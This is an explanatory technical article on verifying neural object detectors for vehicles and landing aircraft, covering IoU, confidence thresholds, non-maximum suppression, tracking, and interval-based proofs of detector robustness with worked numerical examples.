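# Post-processing, tracking and temporal filtering in the verification of object detectors

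## What happens between a camera image and a braking decision?

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "runway", a rectangle around the object, and a confidence score. Driverless cars depend on detectors to find other road users, and researchers are developing detectors that find the runway for a landing aircraft. Verifying a detector means showing, by proof or statistics, that under stated conditions it will not miss a real object or report one that does not exist.

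Most verification methods for neural networks were designed for simpler networks that assign one label to each image, and work on detectors has also largely been limited to single images. But a vehicle does not act on the detector's raw output for a single image; several other programs process that output first. Some discard detections and others fill in missing ones, so a detector error may grow, shrink or disappear before the braking decision.

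### One pedestrian, from image to brake

Suppose a woman steps towards a crosswalk forty metres ahead of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares Autoware with Baidu's Apollo and finds the same sequence of main modules in both: localization, perception, planning and control.

The camera image enters the detector as a grid of numbers. For YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of fast detectors, a typical input is 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values each. The network returns a fixed number of candidate boxes, usually thousands. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes each candidate box as a centre, a width and height, a confidence score and a probability for every class. Many of these boxes lie on the woman, and most of the rest lie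 on nothing of interest.

Next, a confidence threshold removes candidate boxes whose scores are too low. Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.25. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives 0.2 for one camera detector and 0.35 for the default detector, which uses LiDAR (laser range scans). Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box and removes same-class boxes that overlap it strongly, ideally leaving one box per object.

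The tracker takes the detections from the current frame and its record of earlier frames, and returns tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, velocity and identity. Autoware's tracker first predicts where every existing track should be now, then matches the new detections to those predictions, updates the matched tracks, deletes old tracks and finally starts new ones.

Autoware's tracker also combines the sensors. It takes input from up to twelve detectors, which work on camera, LiDAR or radar data, through separate channels. Each channel's settings determine whether it may start a track and whether the tracker relies on its sizes and classes. If one detector misses the woman in one frame, the tracker keeps her track, and a timer sends out her predicted position ten times a second even when a detection result does not arrive.

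Prediction receives the tracks and returns each object's probable path. The planner combines those paths with the map, the traffic lights and the car's own motion to produce a trajectory. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory is usually ten seconds long, with a position, speed and acceleration for every tenth of a second. Here the planner's crosswalk module reduces the planned speed to zero before the crosswalk, and a separate validator checks the result. The controller receives the trajectory and returns a steering angle and an acceleration. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) models braking as negative acceleration, and the controller issues a new command about every 0.03 seconds. The car slows down, which changes the next camera image.

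Autoware's planner also receives obstacle points from the LiDAR that bypass the object detectors and carry no class or identity. It uses them for emergency stops, so the car may brake for a pedestrian whom every detector missed. The car may also fail to brake for a pedestrian whom the camera detector found, if the tracker has not yet started a track or her predicted path leads away from the road.

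Not every driving system has such a chain. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, distinguishes module-based systems such as Autoware and Apollo from end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving. The distinction is becoming less clear, as Autoware 2.0 offers an optional learned planner but still runs the validator after it. Nearly all verification work on detectors assumes a module-based system, where detector errors can pass from stage to stage.

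### When is a detection correct?

A box almost never fits an object exactly, so any definition of a correct detection needs a measure of fit. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the woman's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6.

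Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues use thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 in their experiments, and this box would pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.7. IoU also doesn't measure the direction of an error. A box 10 pixels too far to the left would also score 0.6, although one error places the woman closer to the car's path and the other places her farther from it.

A detection is correct if a surviving box has the right class and its IoU with the real object meets the chosen threshold. A miss, which Liu and colleagues call object disappearance, occurs when no surviving box meets both conditions. A false detection is a surviving box that matches no real object. One badly placed box can produce both errors. If its IoU is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the woman counts as missed and the box counts as a false pedestrian, even though a planner might well brake for it.

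Published definitions of a correct output differ on whether extra boxes are allowed, which matters for proofs. Liu and colleagues accept any output with at least one good box. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) treats images with a single object and requires exactly one box after post-processing, so a duplicate box makes the output wrong.

### What robustness means for a classifier, and what it leaves out for a detector

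The property that researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness, and its standard form belongs to image classifiers. Let f be a classifier that takes an image x and returns one score per class. Let x₀ be a particular image with true label y₀, and ε a small number. Then f is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: arg maxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = y₀

Here ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, and arg max picks the class with the highest score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the property this way: the label must stay correct under every change to the image that moves no pixel value by more than ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the label stay the same as on the original image, so a network that keeps giving the same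 wrong label also counts as robust. A common choice of ε is 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image and too small for anyone to notice.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector's output as a variable-length list of boxes and labels. A tiny change in the image can add or remove an entry, so a robustness property for detectors cannot simply require a single label to stay fixed. It must specify which box counts as a given person's box, and what happens when another candidate scores higher.

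Box coordinates shift a little with almost any change in the input, so every detector would fail a requirement for identical output. The robustness property therefore needs a tolerance, usually a minimum IoU. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general formulation that extends robustness from classification to detection. Extending existing tools to detection is difficult, partly because IoU is a ratio of areas and far from linear. Brückner and colleagues list it, along with NMS and the conversion of raw outputs into coordinates, among the parts that earlier verifiers either do not support or bound only loosely. On one runway image, their verifier found a small perturbation that reduced the IoU of a YOLO model's box from 0.89 to 0.11.

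Even when the definition includes boxes and positions, it covers only one image and its near neighbours, whereas the tracker's current output depends on detections from many earlier frames. A proof for one frame also doesn't carry over to the next. By then the car has moved and the woman has taken part of a step, so many pixels differ by much more than ε and the new image needs its own proof.

Two detectors with the same per-frame miss rate can lose sight of a pedestrian for very different lengths of time. Suppose each runs at ten frames per second and misses her in ten frames out of a hundred. If the misses are scattered, the tracker has to bridge gaps of a tenth of a second, but if they are consecutive, it has to bridge a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023)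 hints at how much detector results can differ from the car's behaviour. It reports an attack that succeeded 71% of the time against the detector but never made the simulated car run a stop sign.

### Proof, sampling, testing and monitoring

Evidence about a detector comes in several strengths, and the stronger kinds tend to cover less of the pipeline.

A sound verification method never declares a property true when some allowed input violates it, although it may fail to reach an answer. *IoUCert*, for example, returns "robust", "non-robust" or "unknown". Sound methods are hard to scale to large networks. Brückner and colleagues report that a complete proof can take minutes per image. They worked with random subsets of 50 images per dataset, replaced one type of network layer with an easier one, and left the interactions between several objects in NMS for later. Liu and colleagues estimate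 that even basic bound propagation (pushing ranges of values through the network layer by layer) could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a full-sized YOLO network. A proof may also fail to hold in the car, because it usually concerns a function on real numbers, while the car's computer works with rounded ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) takes its title from this mismatch.

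A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is weaker than a guarantee for every input. It puts an upper limit, with a given confidence, on the share of inputs from a stated distribution for which the property fails. In the simplest case, if a detector failed on more than 2% of random perturbations, the chance of seeing no failures in 194 independent draws would be below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. So 194 draws without a failure support a failure share of at most 2% with 98% confidence. Liu and colleagues use 37,000 samples for the same failure share and confidence, because they first estimate ranges for all the detector's outputs and then verify NMS over those ranges.

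Two per cent is an upper bound, and the true share may be much lower. But if a detector failed at that rate and the noise changed independently with every frame, it would miss the woman about once every five seconds at ten frames per second. The guarantee also covers only the distribution of random noise that Liu and colleagues sample around one photograph. It does not cover an attacker's search for the worst perturbation, or the way a wet road at dusk changes the image.

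Testing runs the system on chosen inputs. One failure is conclusive, but no number of successes rules out failure on the untested inputs. With ε at 1/255, a single 640 by 640 colour image has up to 3 to the power of 1,228,800 neighbours, far too many to test. However, testing can be applied to the whole vehicle, including the tracker and brakes, while proofs about the detector cover much less of the system.

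Run-time monitoring checks for problems while the system operates, rather than providing guarantees in advance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, scores a monitor by the dangerous images it rejects, the dangerous images it lets through and the safe images it rejects by mistake. The last measure matters because a monitor that rejected every image would let no dangerous ones through, but the aircraft could never use its detector.

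A low confidence score can flag a doubtful box but is of little use for misses. *TRIM* (2026), which covers monitors for LiDAR detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate box at all. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore trains a monitor directly on whether the detector has missed a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that detecting an anomaly does not help once it is too late to intervene safely. At 50 km/h, for example, an alarm five metres before the crosswalk leaves any car too little distance to stop. Monitors can also fail because of stale data or a badly set threshold.

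Ishii combined these kinds of evidence, using a proof assistant to prove that an abstract model of Autoware's controller brings the vehicle to its target points within stated margins, then checking recorded simulation runs to see how closely the real code kept to the model's assumptions. The simulated vehicle reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. But the proof takes the trajectory as given and doesn't show that it is safe. If the earlier stages lose a pedestrian and the trajectory runs through them, the controller will follow it just as closely.

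Proofs exist for a simplified detector on one image at the start of the chain and for a model of the controller at the end. NMS, the tracker, the other sensors, prediction and the planner come between them, so a result about single images does not carry over directly to the braking decision. This leaves open which property of a detector, if verified, would let us determine how the system behaves.

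## How do confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression decide which boxes survive?

Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO26 detector, says the model returns 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640 by 640 image. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 for a YOLO design with three boxes in every grid cell.

Many of these boxes cover the same object because a conventional detector scores each box on its own, as Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) explain in *Learning non-maximum suppression*. Two boxes that overlap strongly contain almost the same pixels, so they get similar scores. Training adds to the effect because it usually treats every box close to a real object as correct.

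### Greedy suppression, step by step

NMS is usually greedy, meaning it keeps the highest-scoring remaining box at each step and never reverses that choice. Besides the confidence threshold, it needs a suppression threshold, the IoU at which two boxes count as duplicates.

1. Delete every candidate box whose score is below the confidence threshold.
2. Take the remaining boxes of one class and sort them by score.
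3. Keep the highest-scoring box and delete every other box whose IoU with it reaches the suppression threshold.
4. Repeat step 3 with the boxes still in the list until the list is empty.
5. Do the same for every other class.

Liu and colleagues characterise the result without the loop. Let ι be the confidence threshold and η the suppression threshold. The output then obeys three rules:

- Every kept box has a score of at least ι.
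- For every deleted box with a score of at least ι, there is a kept box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least η with it.
- Any two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

If no two scores are equal, only one set of boxes satisfies all three rules. The top-scoring box of a class must stay, because no other box scores high enough to justify deleting it. Every box that overlaps it by η or more must then go, the best of the rest must stay, and so on down the list, as in the loop. If two overlapping boxes tie, the rules allow either one to be kept. The rules are more convenient than the loop for a proof because a solver can treat them as constraints on the boxes and scores.

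### What the two thresholds trade off

A higher confidence threshold gives fewer false boxes and more missed objects. In non-maximum suppression, only a box with an equal or higher score can delete another, so raising the confidence threshold never brings a deleted box back.

Benchmarks measure the trade-off between precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) with average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. *DETRPose* (2025) reports that raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.25 lowered AP from 50.0 to 45.5 for YOLOv8 and from 50.3 to 45.7 for YOLO11. The loss comes from discarding correct boxes that scored below 0.25, since removing false boxes from the bottom of the ranking cannot lower AP.

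Very low thresholds therefore tend to raise AP. Hosang and colleagues point out that a false box does not lower AP if it scores lower than every correct one. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) got their best YOLOv8 result with a confidence threshold of 0.001. Autoware's thresholds of 0.2 and 0.35 are hundreds of times higher, because a planner would have to treat each surviving false box as an obstacle. A published AP thus describes a detector that reports many more boxes than the one in the car, although some trackers use low-scoring boxes to continue an existing track.

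The suppression threshold has a different trade-off, between missing objects in crowds and keeping duplicate boxes. Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and their true boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, offset horizontally by 12 pixels. The boxes share 2,800 square pixels and together cover 5,200, so their IoU is 0.54. With a suppression threshold of 0.45, NMS keeps only one of them. With 0.7 it keeps both, but it would also keep two boxes 12 pixels apart on a single pedestrian. NMS uses only boxes, classes and scores, which can be identical in the two cases. Hosang and colleagues conclude that when objects are close together, greedy NMS has to give up either precision or recall, whatever its setting.

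This has little effect on average results. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8's AP stayed between 52.1 and 52.9 for suppression thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, probably because most objects in ordinary photographs don't have a close neighbour of the same class.

The definition of object disappearance also misses some failures in crowds. Liu and colleagues check separately whether each object has a surviving box that fits it. If the only surviving box fits the front pedestrian exactly, its IoU with the pedestrian behind is 0.54. At a required IoU of 0.5, neither pedestrian counts as having disappeared, although the car has only one box for two people. Benchmarks would record a miss because they let each box count for only one object.

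Raising the suppression threshold can delete a box that a lower threshold kept. Suppose three boxes of the same class and size, P, Q and R, are each 100 pixels wide, with Q 29 pixels to the right of P and R 21 pixels to the right of Q. P scores highest and R lowest. The IoU is 0.55 between P and Q, 0.65 between Q and R, and 0.33 between P and R. At a threshold of 0.5, P deletes Q, and R survives. At 0.6, Q survives and deletes R. A proof for one threshold therefore does not carry over to a slightly higher one.

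### Two boxes whose scores change places

NMS depends on the order of the scores, so a tiny change in two numbers can replace a good box with a bad one. Suppose a real object has a true box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector puts two boxes of that size and the right class on it. Box A lies 8 pixels too far to the right and box B 38 pixels too far to the right. For boxes of equal size with a sideways shift of d pixels, the IoU is (100 − d) / (100 + d):

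| Pair | Shift | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A and the true box | 8 | 92 / 108 = 0.85 |
| B and the true box | 38 | 62 / 138 = 0.45 |
| A and B | 30 | 70 / 130 = 0.54 |

The suppression threshold is 0.45, and a correct detection needs an IoU of 0.5 with the ground truth. At first, box A scores 0.62 and box B scores 0.60. NMS keeps A and deletes B because their IoU of 0.54 exceeds 0.45, which leaves one well-placed box.

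Now a slight change in the image moves A's score to 0.60 and B's to 0.61. NMS keeps B and deletes A. B's IoU with the true box is just under 0.45, so the object counts as missed and B counts as a false detection. Neither box has moved or changed class, and both scores are still far above a confidence threshold of 0.25.

With a suppression threshold of 0.7, both boxes would survive in either case. The object would count as found, but with a permanent false detection next to it.

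### How objects disappear and false ones appear

The table lists the ways a well-placed box can fail to reach the tracker, including the one in the example, and the ways false boxes can get through. The last column concerns whether the good box keeps the right class and a score above the confidence threshold, which is the property that carries over most naturally from classifiers.

| Event | Result | Does the per-box property prevent it? |
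|---|---|---|
| The good box's score falls below the confidence threshold | Disappearance | Yes |
| The good box changes class | Disappearance, plus a box of the wrong class | Yes |
| The good box moves too far from the object | Disappearance and false appearance | No |
| A worse box of the same class outscores the good box and deletes it | Disappearance and false appearance | No |
| Higher-scoring boxes use up the permitted number of detections | Disappearance | No |
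| A box on the background rises above the confidence threshold | False appearance | No |
| A badly placed duplicate is no longer close enough to a better box, or that box drops out | False appearance | Only in part |

The events can combine. If box A changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", NMS no longer compares it with B, which is still a "pedestrian", so B survives too. The output then has a cyclist box in the right place and a pedestrian box in the wrong one. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, the cyclist box is a class misidentification and the pedestrian box is a false appearance.

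How often each route occurs depends on the conditions. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced every missed object to the part of the detector that lost it. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects in COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. In most of these misses, the detector produced well-placed boxes, but none scored above the threshold for any class. In roughly a tenth, the detector confused the object with another class.

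NMS caused about 7% of the misses on COCO by deleting a good box, which affected roughly one in fifty of all objects. In low-light photographs, the share of misses rose to about 13%. Miller and colleagues attribute these cases to badly calibrated scores, since NMS relies on the best-placed box also having the highest score. Their procedure counts every object that had a correct box before NMS and none after it, so the count can include people whose box NMS deleted because it overlapped a neighbour's.

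The pattern changed again on images from robots. In underground tunnels, low scores caused 83% to 95% of misses, while for household objects at unusual angles the main cause was confusion between classes. All of these images were natural, so the results do not measure how often an attacker could exploit suppression by reversing the order of two scores, which is all such an attack requires.

Miller and colleagues also found that when an output box is badly placed, the detector has usually produced a better one that was discarded because of its score. The part of the network that adjusts coordinates caused at most 2.5% of the misses on COCO. An engineer who looked only at the final output would tend to repair that part, even though the problem is more often in the scoring.

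In the example, box A satisfies the per-box classification property throughout but is still deleted. Adding a minimum IoU for A would not help, because its deletion depends on B. Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a correct detection to survive. Under every allowed change to the image, one box must keep the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the real object, and no badly placed box of that class may overlap it by η or more while scoring at least as high. If NMS deletes the good box because it overlaps a kept box, this condition ensures that the kept box is also well placed, so a correct detection remains.

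False appearances are easier to rule out one box at a time, since NMS deletes boxes but never creates or moves them. If every candidate box that can pass the confidence threshold fits a real object, no false box can survive. Liu and colleagues check for false appearances this way, ignoring suppression. Their check is strict, however, because box B would fail even if box A always deleted it.

### Merging boxes instead of choosing one

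Changing the post-processing can also protect a good box. Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, proposed non-max-inclusion for the area close to the vehicle, where a miss is most dangerous. Like NMS, the algorithm filters and sorts the boxes and takes the one with the highest score. Instead of deleting the boxes that strongly overlap it, the algorithm then outputs one larger box that contains the whole group.

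Cheng worked with PIXOR, a detector that finds cars in LiDAR scans and makes a separate prediction for each 0.4 by 0.4 metre square. Cheng's training method treats a prediction as perfect if it lies within a fixed tolerance of the labelled car. Cheng uses that tolerance to calculate how much to enlarge a predicted box to guarantee that it contains the car. Ordinary non-maximum suppression (NMS) breaks this guarantee because it may delete the enlarged box in favour of a higher-scoring neighbour that lacks the guarantee. Under non-max-inclusion, every box above the confidence threshold ends up inside some output box, so if one of these boxes contains the car, an output box does too. The guarantee covers labelled examples on which the training error has reached zero, and a variant extends it to small changes in the network's internal values. It doesn't cover new scenes in general.

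If the true box runs from pixel 0 to pixel 100, non-max-inclusion merges the two boxes above into one that runs from pixel 8 to pixel 138. Its IoU with the true box is 9,200 / 13,800, or 0.67, whichever of the two boxes scores higher, so the reversal of their scores no longer matters. But the merged box still leaves out the object's first 8 pixels, which is why Cheng also needs the enlargement.

The drawback is that the boxes can become too large. In Cheng's preliminary test on the KITTI driving dataset, the algorithm sometimes had to merge up to 20 boxes for one vehicle, which could add 60% to its width and 30% to its length. Some of this comes from the prototype, which Cheng calls non-optimal and which enlarged boxes in fixed steps of 10% in width and 5% in length. With a 60% increase, a car 1.8 metres wide would get a box 2.9 metres wide, and in the next lane it would seem about half a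 metre closer than it is. In dense traffic, the algorithm could also merge neighbouring vehicles into a single obstacle.

Cheng accepts such errors as a loss of performance rather than safety, but only for automated driving. In a driver-assistance system, where the driver remains responsible, Cheng considers false detections the greater danger because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

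### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Hosang and colleagues identified two requirements for a detector to work without NMS. Training must penalise double detections, and the network must process neighbouring boxes together so that it can give a low score to a box on an object that another box already covers. Their solution was a second network that rescored the boxes.

DETR, a transformer-based detector from 2020, detects objects and suppresses duplicate boxes within one network. It has a fixed number of prediction slots, and during training a matching procedure pairs each real object with exactly one slot. The other slots learn to output "background". RT-DETR, by Zhao and colleagues, made the approach fast enough for real-time use.

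YOLOv10 has two output branches on the same network. One learns from many boxes per object, which gives a richer training signal, and the other learns to produce a single box per object. Only the single-box branch runs in operation. YOLO26 uses the same design, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present in *Ultralytics YOLO26* as a way to avoid NMS, on which they say most YOLO detectors still rely.

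These detectors have no suppression threshold and do not compare overlaps. They keep the confidence threshold, and YOLO26's single-box branch also ranks its candidates and keeps at most 300. Of the three rules for NMS, only the one about minimum scores still holds by construction, so two surviving boxes can cover the same object. *OV-DEIM* (2026) describes duplicates as naturally avoided in DETR-style detectors. *MDS-DETR* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the matching encourages duplicate-free output, and adds a separate duplicate suppressor to the network. The weaker claim is the safer assumption for verification, because training rewards single detections but cannot guarantee them on new images.

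Removing NMS also does not solve the problem of the two boxes, because the network still has to give one slot a high score and its neighbours low ones. A small change in the image could move the high score from a well-placed slot to a badly placed one, or leave every slot below the confidence threshold. The choice between duplicates is then part of the network, where it is much harder for a verifier to analyse than in the three short rules of NMS.

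NMS is also still used in practice. Ultralytics at first described YOLO26 as "NMS-free by default", but by November 2026 the model ran with NMS unless the user switched it off. Ultralytics' *New Release* note for version 8.4.142 gives "stronger default accuracy" as the reason for the change. In Ultralytics' figures, NMS raises mean AP (the average over all classes) by 0.6 to 0.8 points, for example from 56.9 to 57.5 for the largest model.

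The choice can also depend on the hardware. According to Ultralytics, several export formats for phones and embedded chips cannot run the single-box branch and fall back to the branch that needs NMS. The default is the single-box branch for one type of accelerator and NMS on the host computer for another. Two devices running the same trained model can therefore select boxes differently, so evidence about YOLO26 has to concern the exported version that the vehicle runs.

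### Suppression takes time

Running time also needs verifying, because a correct box is of little use if it arrives too late. The running time of NMS depends on the scene. Zhao and colleagues timed the core NMS step for YOLOv8 on a data-centre GPU at 2.36 milliseconds with a confidence threshold of 0.001, and 1.06 milliseconds with a threshold of 0.05, which left fewer boxes to compare. A car at 50 km/h travels about three centimetres in 2.36 milliseconds. In the *DETRPose* tests, raising the threshold to 0.25 saved only 3% to 4% of the detector's total time.

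Unusual images are the greater concern because they can slow NMS down. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), the running time of NMS grows with the square of the number of candidate boxes once that number passes a certain level. This happens because NMS may have to compare every pair of boxes, and 100 boxes make 4,950 pairs while 8,400 make about 35 million. An attacker could exploit this with an image that pushes many candidate boxes above the confidence threshold. The system would then receive its detections late, even if they were all correct.

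Published speeds rarely address the worst case. *GTR* (2026), for instance, times detectors with NMS on 5,000 images because NMS time varies with the number of boxes, but it compares the models by their median times. A braking system needs an upper limit on that time, which exists because the network's output has a fixed size. Engineers can estimate the limit by timing NMS with every candidate box above the threshold and little overlap between them.

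Detectors without NMS do almost the same amount of work for every image. But as *TrackFlood* (2026) points out, the tracker's workload still grows with the number of boxes it receives, so an image that produces too many detections can delay the tracker instead.

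## What has been proved about detectors before non-maximum suppression?

Applying the three rules of NMS in a proof requires first determining which boxes and scores the network can produce when the image changes slightly. Most sound verification of detectors has focused on this first step. Between 2024 and 2026, the proofs progressed from networks that output a single box to small versions of real detectors with hundreds of candidate boxes. They still cover only one object in one image and stop before NMS.

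### Bounding a network's output with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) runs a network once on ranges of values instead of separately on every allowed image. Each pixel value becomes an interval that contains all its allowed values, and each operation computes an output interval from its input intervals. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest.

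One example is a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its two hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is y = h₁ − h₂.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| y | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

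ReLU changes nothing here because both hidden values are positive, so y always equals 2x₂. IBP gives an interval twice as wide because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂. But h₁ is largest when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ is smallest when x₁ is 0.4, so no single input produces both.

The IBP interval is sound because it contains every possible output. But if safety required y to stay above 0.1, IBP could not prove that y does, even though it is true. In a deep network, the interval's excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

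CROWN, a more precise method, keeps formulas instead of numbers for as long as possible. It would write y as (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), cancel x₁ and find the exact range. It loses precision where the input to a ReLU may be negative or positive, because it must replace the bend in the function with straight lines above and below it. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound.

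### Why the IoU formula makes the bounds looser

The coordinates of a predicted box enter the IoU formula several times, through the box's own area, the intersection and the union. IBP treats these as if they could vary independently. Suppose a real object fills the square from 0 to 100 in both directions. The predicted box matches it exactly at the top, bottom and right, but its left edge may lie anywhere from 0 to 20. IBP then calculates:

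- **Area of the predicted box:** 8,000 to 10,000
- **Intersection:** 8,000 to 10,000
- **Union** (10,000 plus the box's area minus the intersection): 8,000 to 12,000
- **IoU:** 8,000 / 12,000 to 10,000 / 8,000, or 0.67 to 1.25

An IoU of 1.25 is impossible. The predicted box always lies inside the object, so the union is always 10,000 and the true IoU ranges from 0.8 to 1. If the required IoU were 0.7, IBP would fail to prove the property even though it holds.

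*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) removed this source of looseness with a method called IBP IoU or VerifIoU. Moving one edge of a box towards the matching edge of the real object never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are, so the IoU is highest when every edge is as close to the real one as its interval allows. It is lowest at a box whose edges are each at one end of their intervals, so the method has only sixteen boxes to check. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the method sets the lower bound to zero.

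These bounds are exact for the given edge intervals, but an ordinary verifier computes those intervals and may make them too wide. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested the method on networks that output only four coordinates. Their runway network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The layer sizes imply about 16.9 million parameters, more than 99% of them in a single layer. A smaller network, with about 2 million parameters, locates a handwritten digit on a black background.

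The runway images, 256 by 256 pixels, came from LARD, a dataset for vision-based landing. They showed one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. Cohen and colleagues used 40 images for each network and required an IoU of 0.5. The table gives the share of runway boxes they proved stable using edge intervals from CROWN.

| Change to the image | Size of change | IBP for the IoU formula | Exact IoU bounds |
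|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact IoU bounds help, but only if the network bounds are tight enough. With edge intervals from IBP, the method proved nothing. The exact bounds added negligible time compared with bounding the network.

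The allowed changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.004 is about one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and white noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a step, too little for such an image to record. Robustness to white noise is harder to verify because each pixel may change independently, whereas a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel.

The guaranteed IoU also depended on distance. Along one landing approach, with a brightness change of 0.002, it fell to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. This is a lower bound, so the actual IoU may have been higher, but the method could not rule out a miss there.

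Cohen and colleagues also considered a landing system in which a second network receives the part of the image inside the runway box and locates the runway's corners. For full success on the test images, their detector tolerated white noise of 0.0002, while a second network from a separate study tolerated only 0.00000001. They take the smaller number as the limit for the whole system, and call this combination naive. A change in the image can move the runway box, so that the second network receives a different crop. A proof about noise on a fixed crop does not cover this case.

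### Adding the IoU test to the network

A verifier can also avoid calculating the IoU. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, a later version of the paper by Raviv and colleagues, rewrote the requirement without a division. With A_I for the area of the intersection, A_U for the area of the union and τ for the required IoU:

A_I / A_U > τ exactly when A_I − τ · A_U > 0

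They added layers to the end of the network to calculate both areas and then this difference. With these layers, a verifier built for classifiers only has to show that one output is always positive.

The bounds can still be loose after the division is removed. In the example with the uncertain left edge, IBP's lower bound on the difference for τ = 0.7 would be 8,000 − 0.7 × 12,000 = −400, although the true minimum is 1,000. A verifier also has to approximate the areas, because they are products of two uncertain lengths. However, removing the division lets a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, work on the network and the IoU test together. The tool can also search for counterexamples, which are allowed images on which the detector fails.

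Elboher and colleagues define three failures:

- **Misdetection:** no predicted box overlaps a certain real object enough.
- **Misclassification:** no predicted box both overlaps the object enough and has the right class.
- **Overdetection:** a predicted box does not match any real object in both position and class.

The definitions also compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. Having fewer boxes than objects counts as a misdetection, which would catch two pedestrians sharing one surviving box. But a false box elsewhere in the image would make the numbers equal and hide the missing box.

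In the experiments, each image has one object and each network outputs one box. A misplaced box is then both a misdetection and an overdetection, so one check covers both. The verifier can also check position and class separately and combine the results. Separate checks would not work with several boxes, because one box could pass the position check and another the class check even if no box passed both.

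The networks follow Cohen and colleagues' designs, with an added output for the class. On German traffic signs, the results depended heavily on the required IoU. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the verifier found counterexamples for 4 of 100 images at a required IoU of 0.5, 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7. With changes of up to 0.0001, raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of proofs from 100 to 55. A claim that a detector is robust is therefore hard to interpret without the IoU threshold.

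Elboher and colleagues also compared their method with VerifIoU, using a limit of five minutes per query. The table shows the strongest version of VerifIoU in that comparison.

| Images | Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 | 2.7 s |
| Digits | Cohen and colleagues | 240 | 0 | 440 | 0.01 s |
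| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 | 1.6 s |
| Runways | Cohen and colleagues | 263 | 0 | 457 | 0.01 s |

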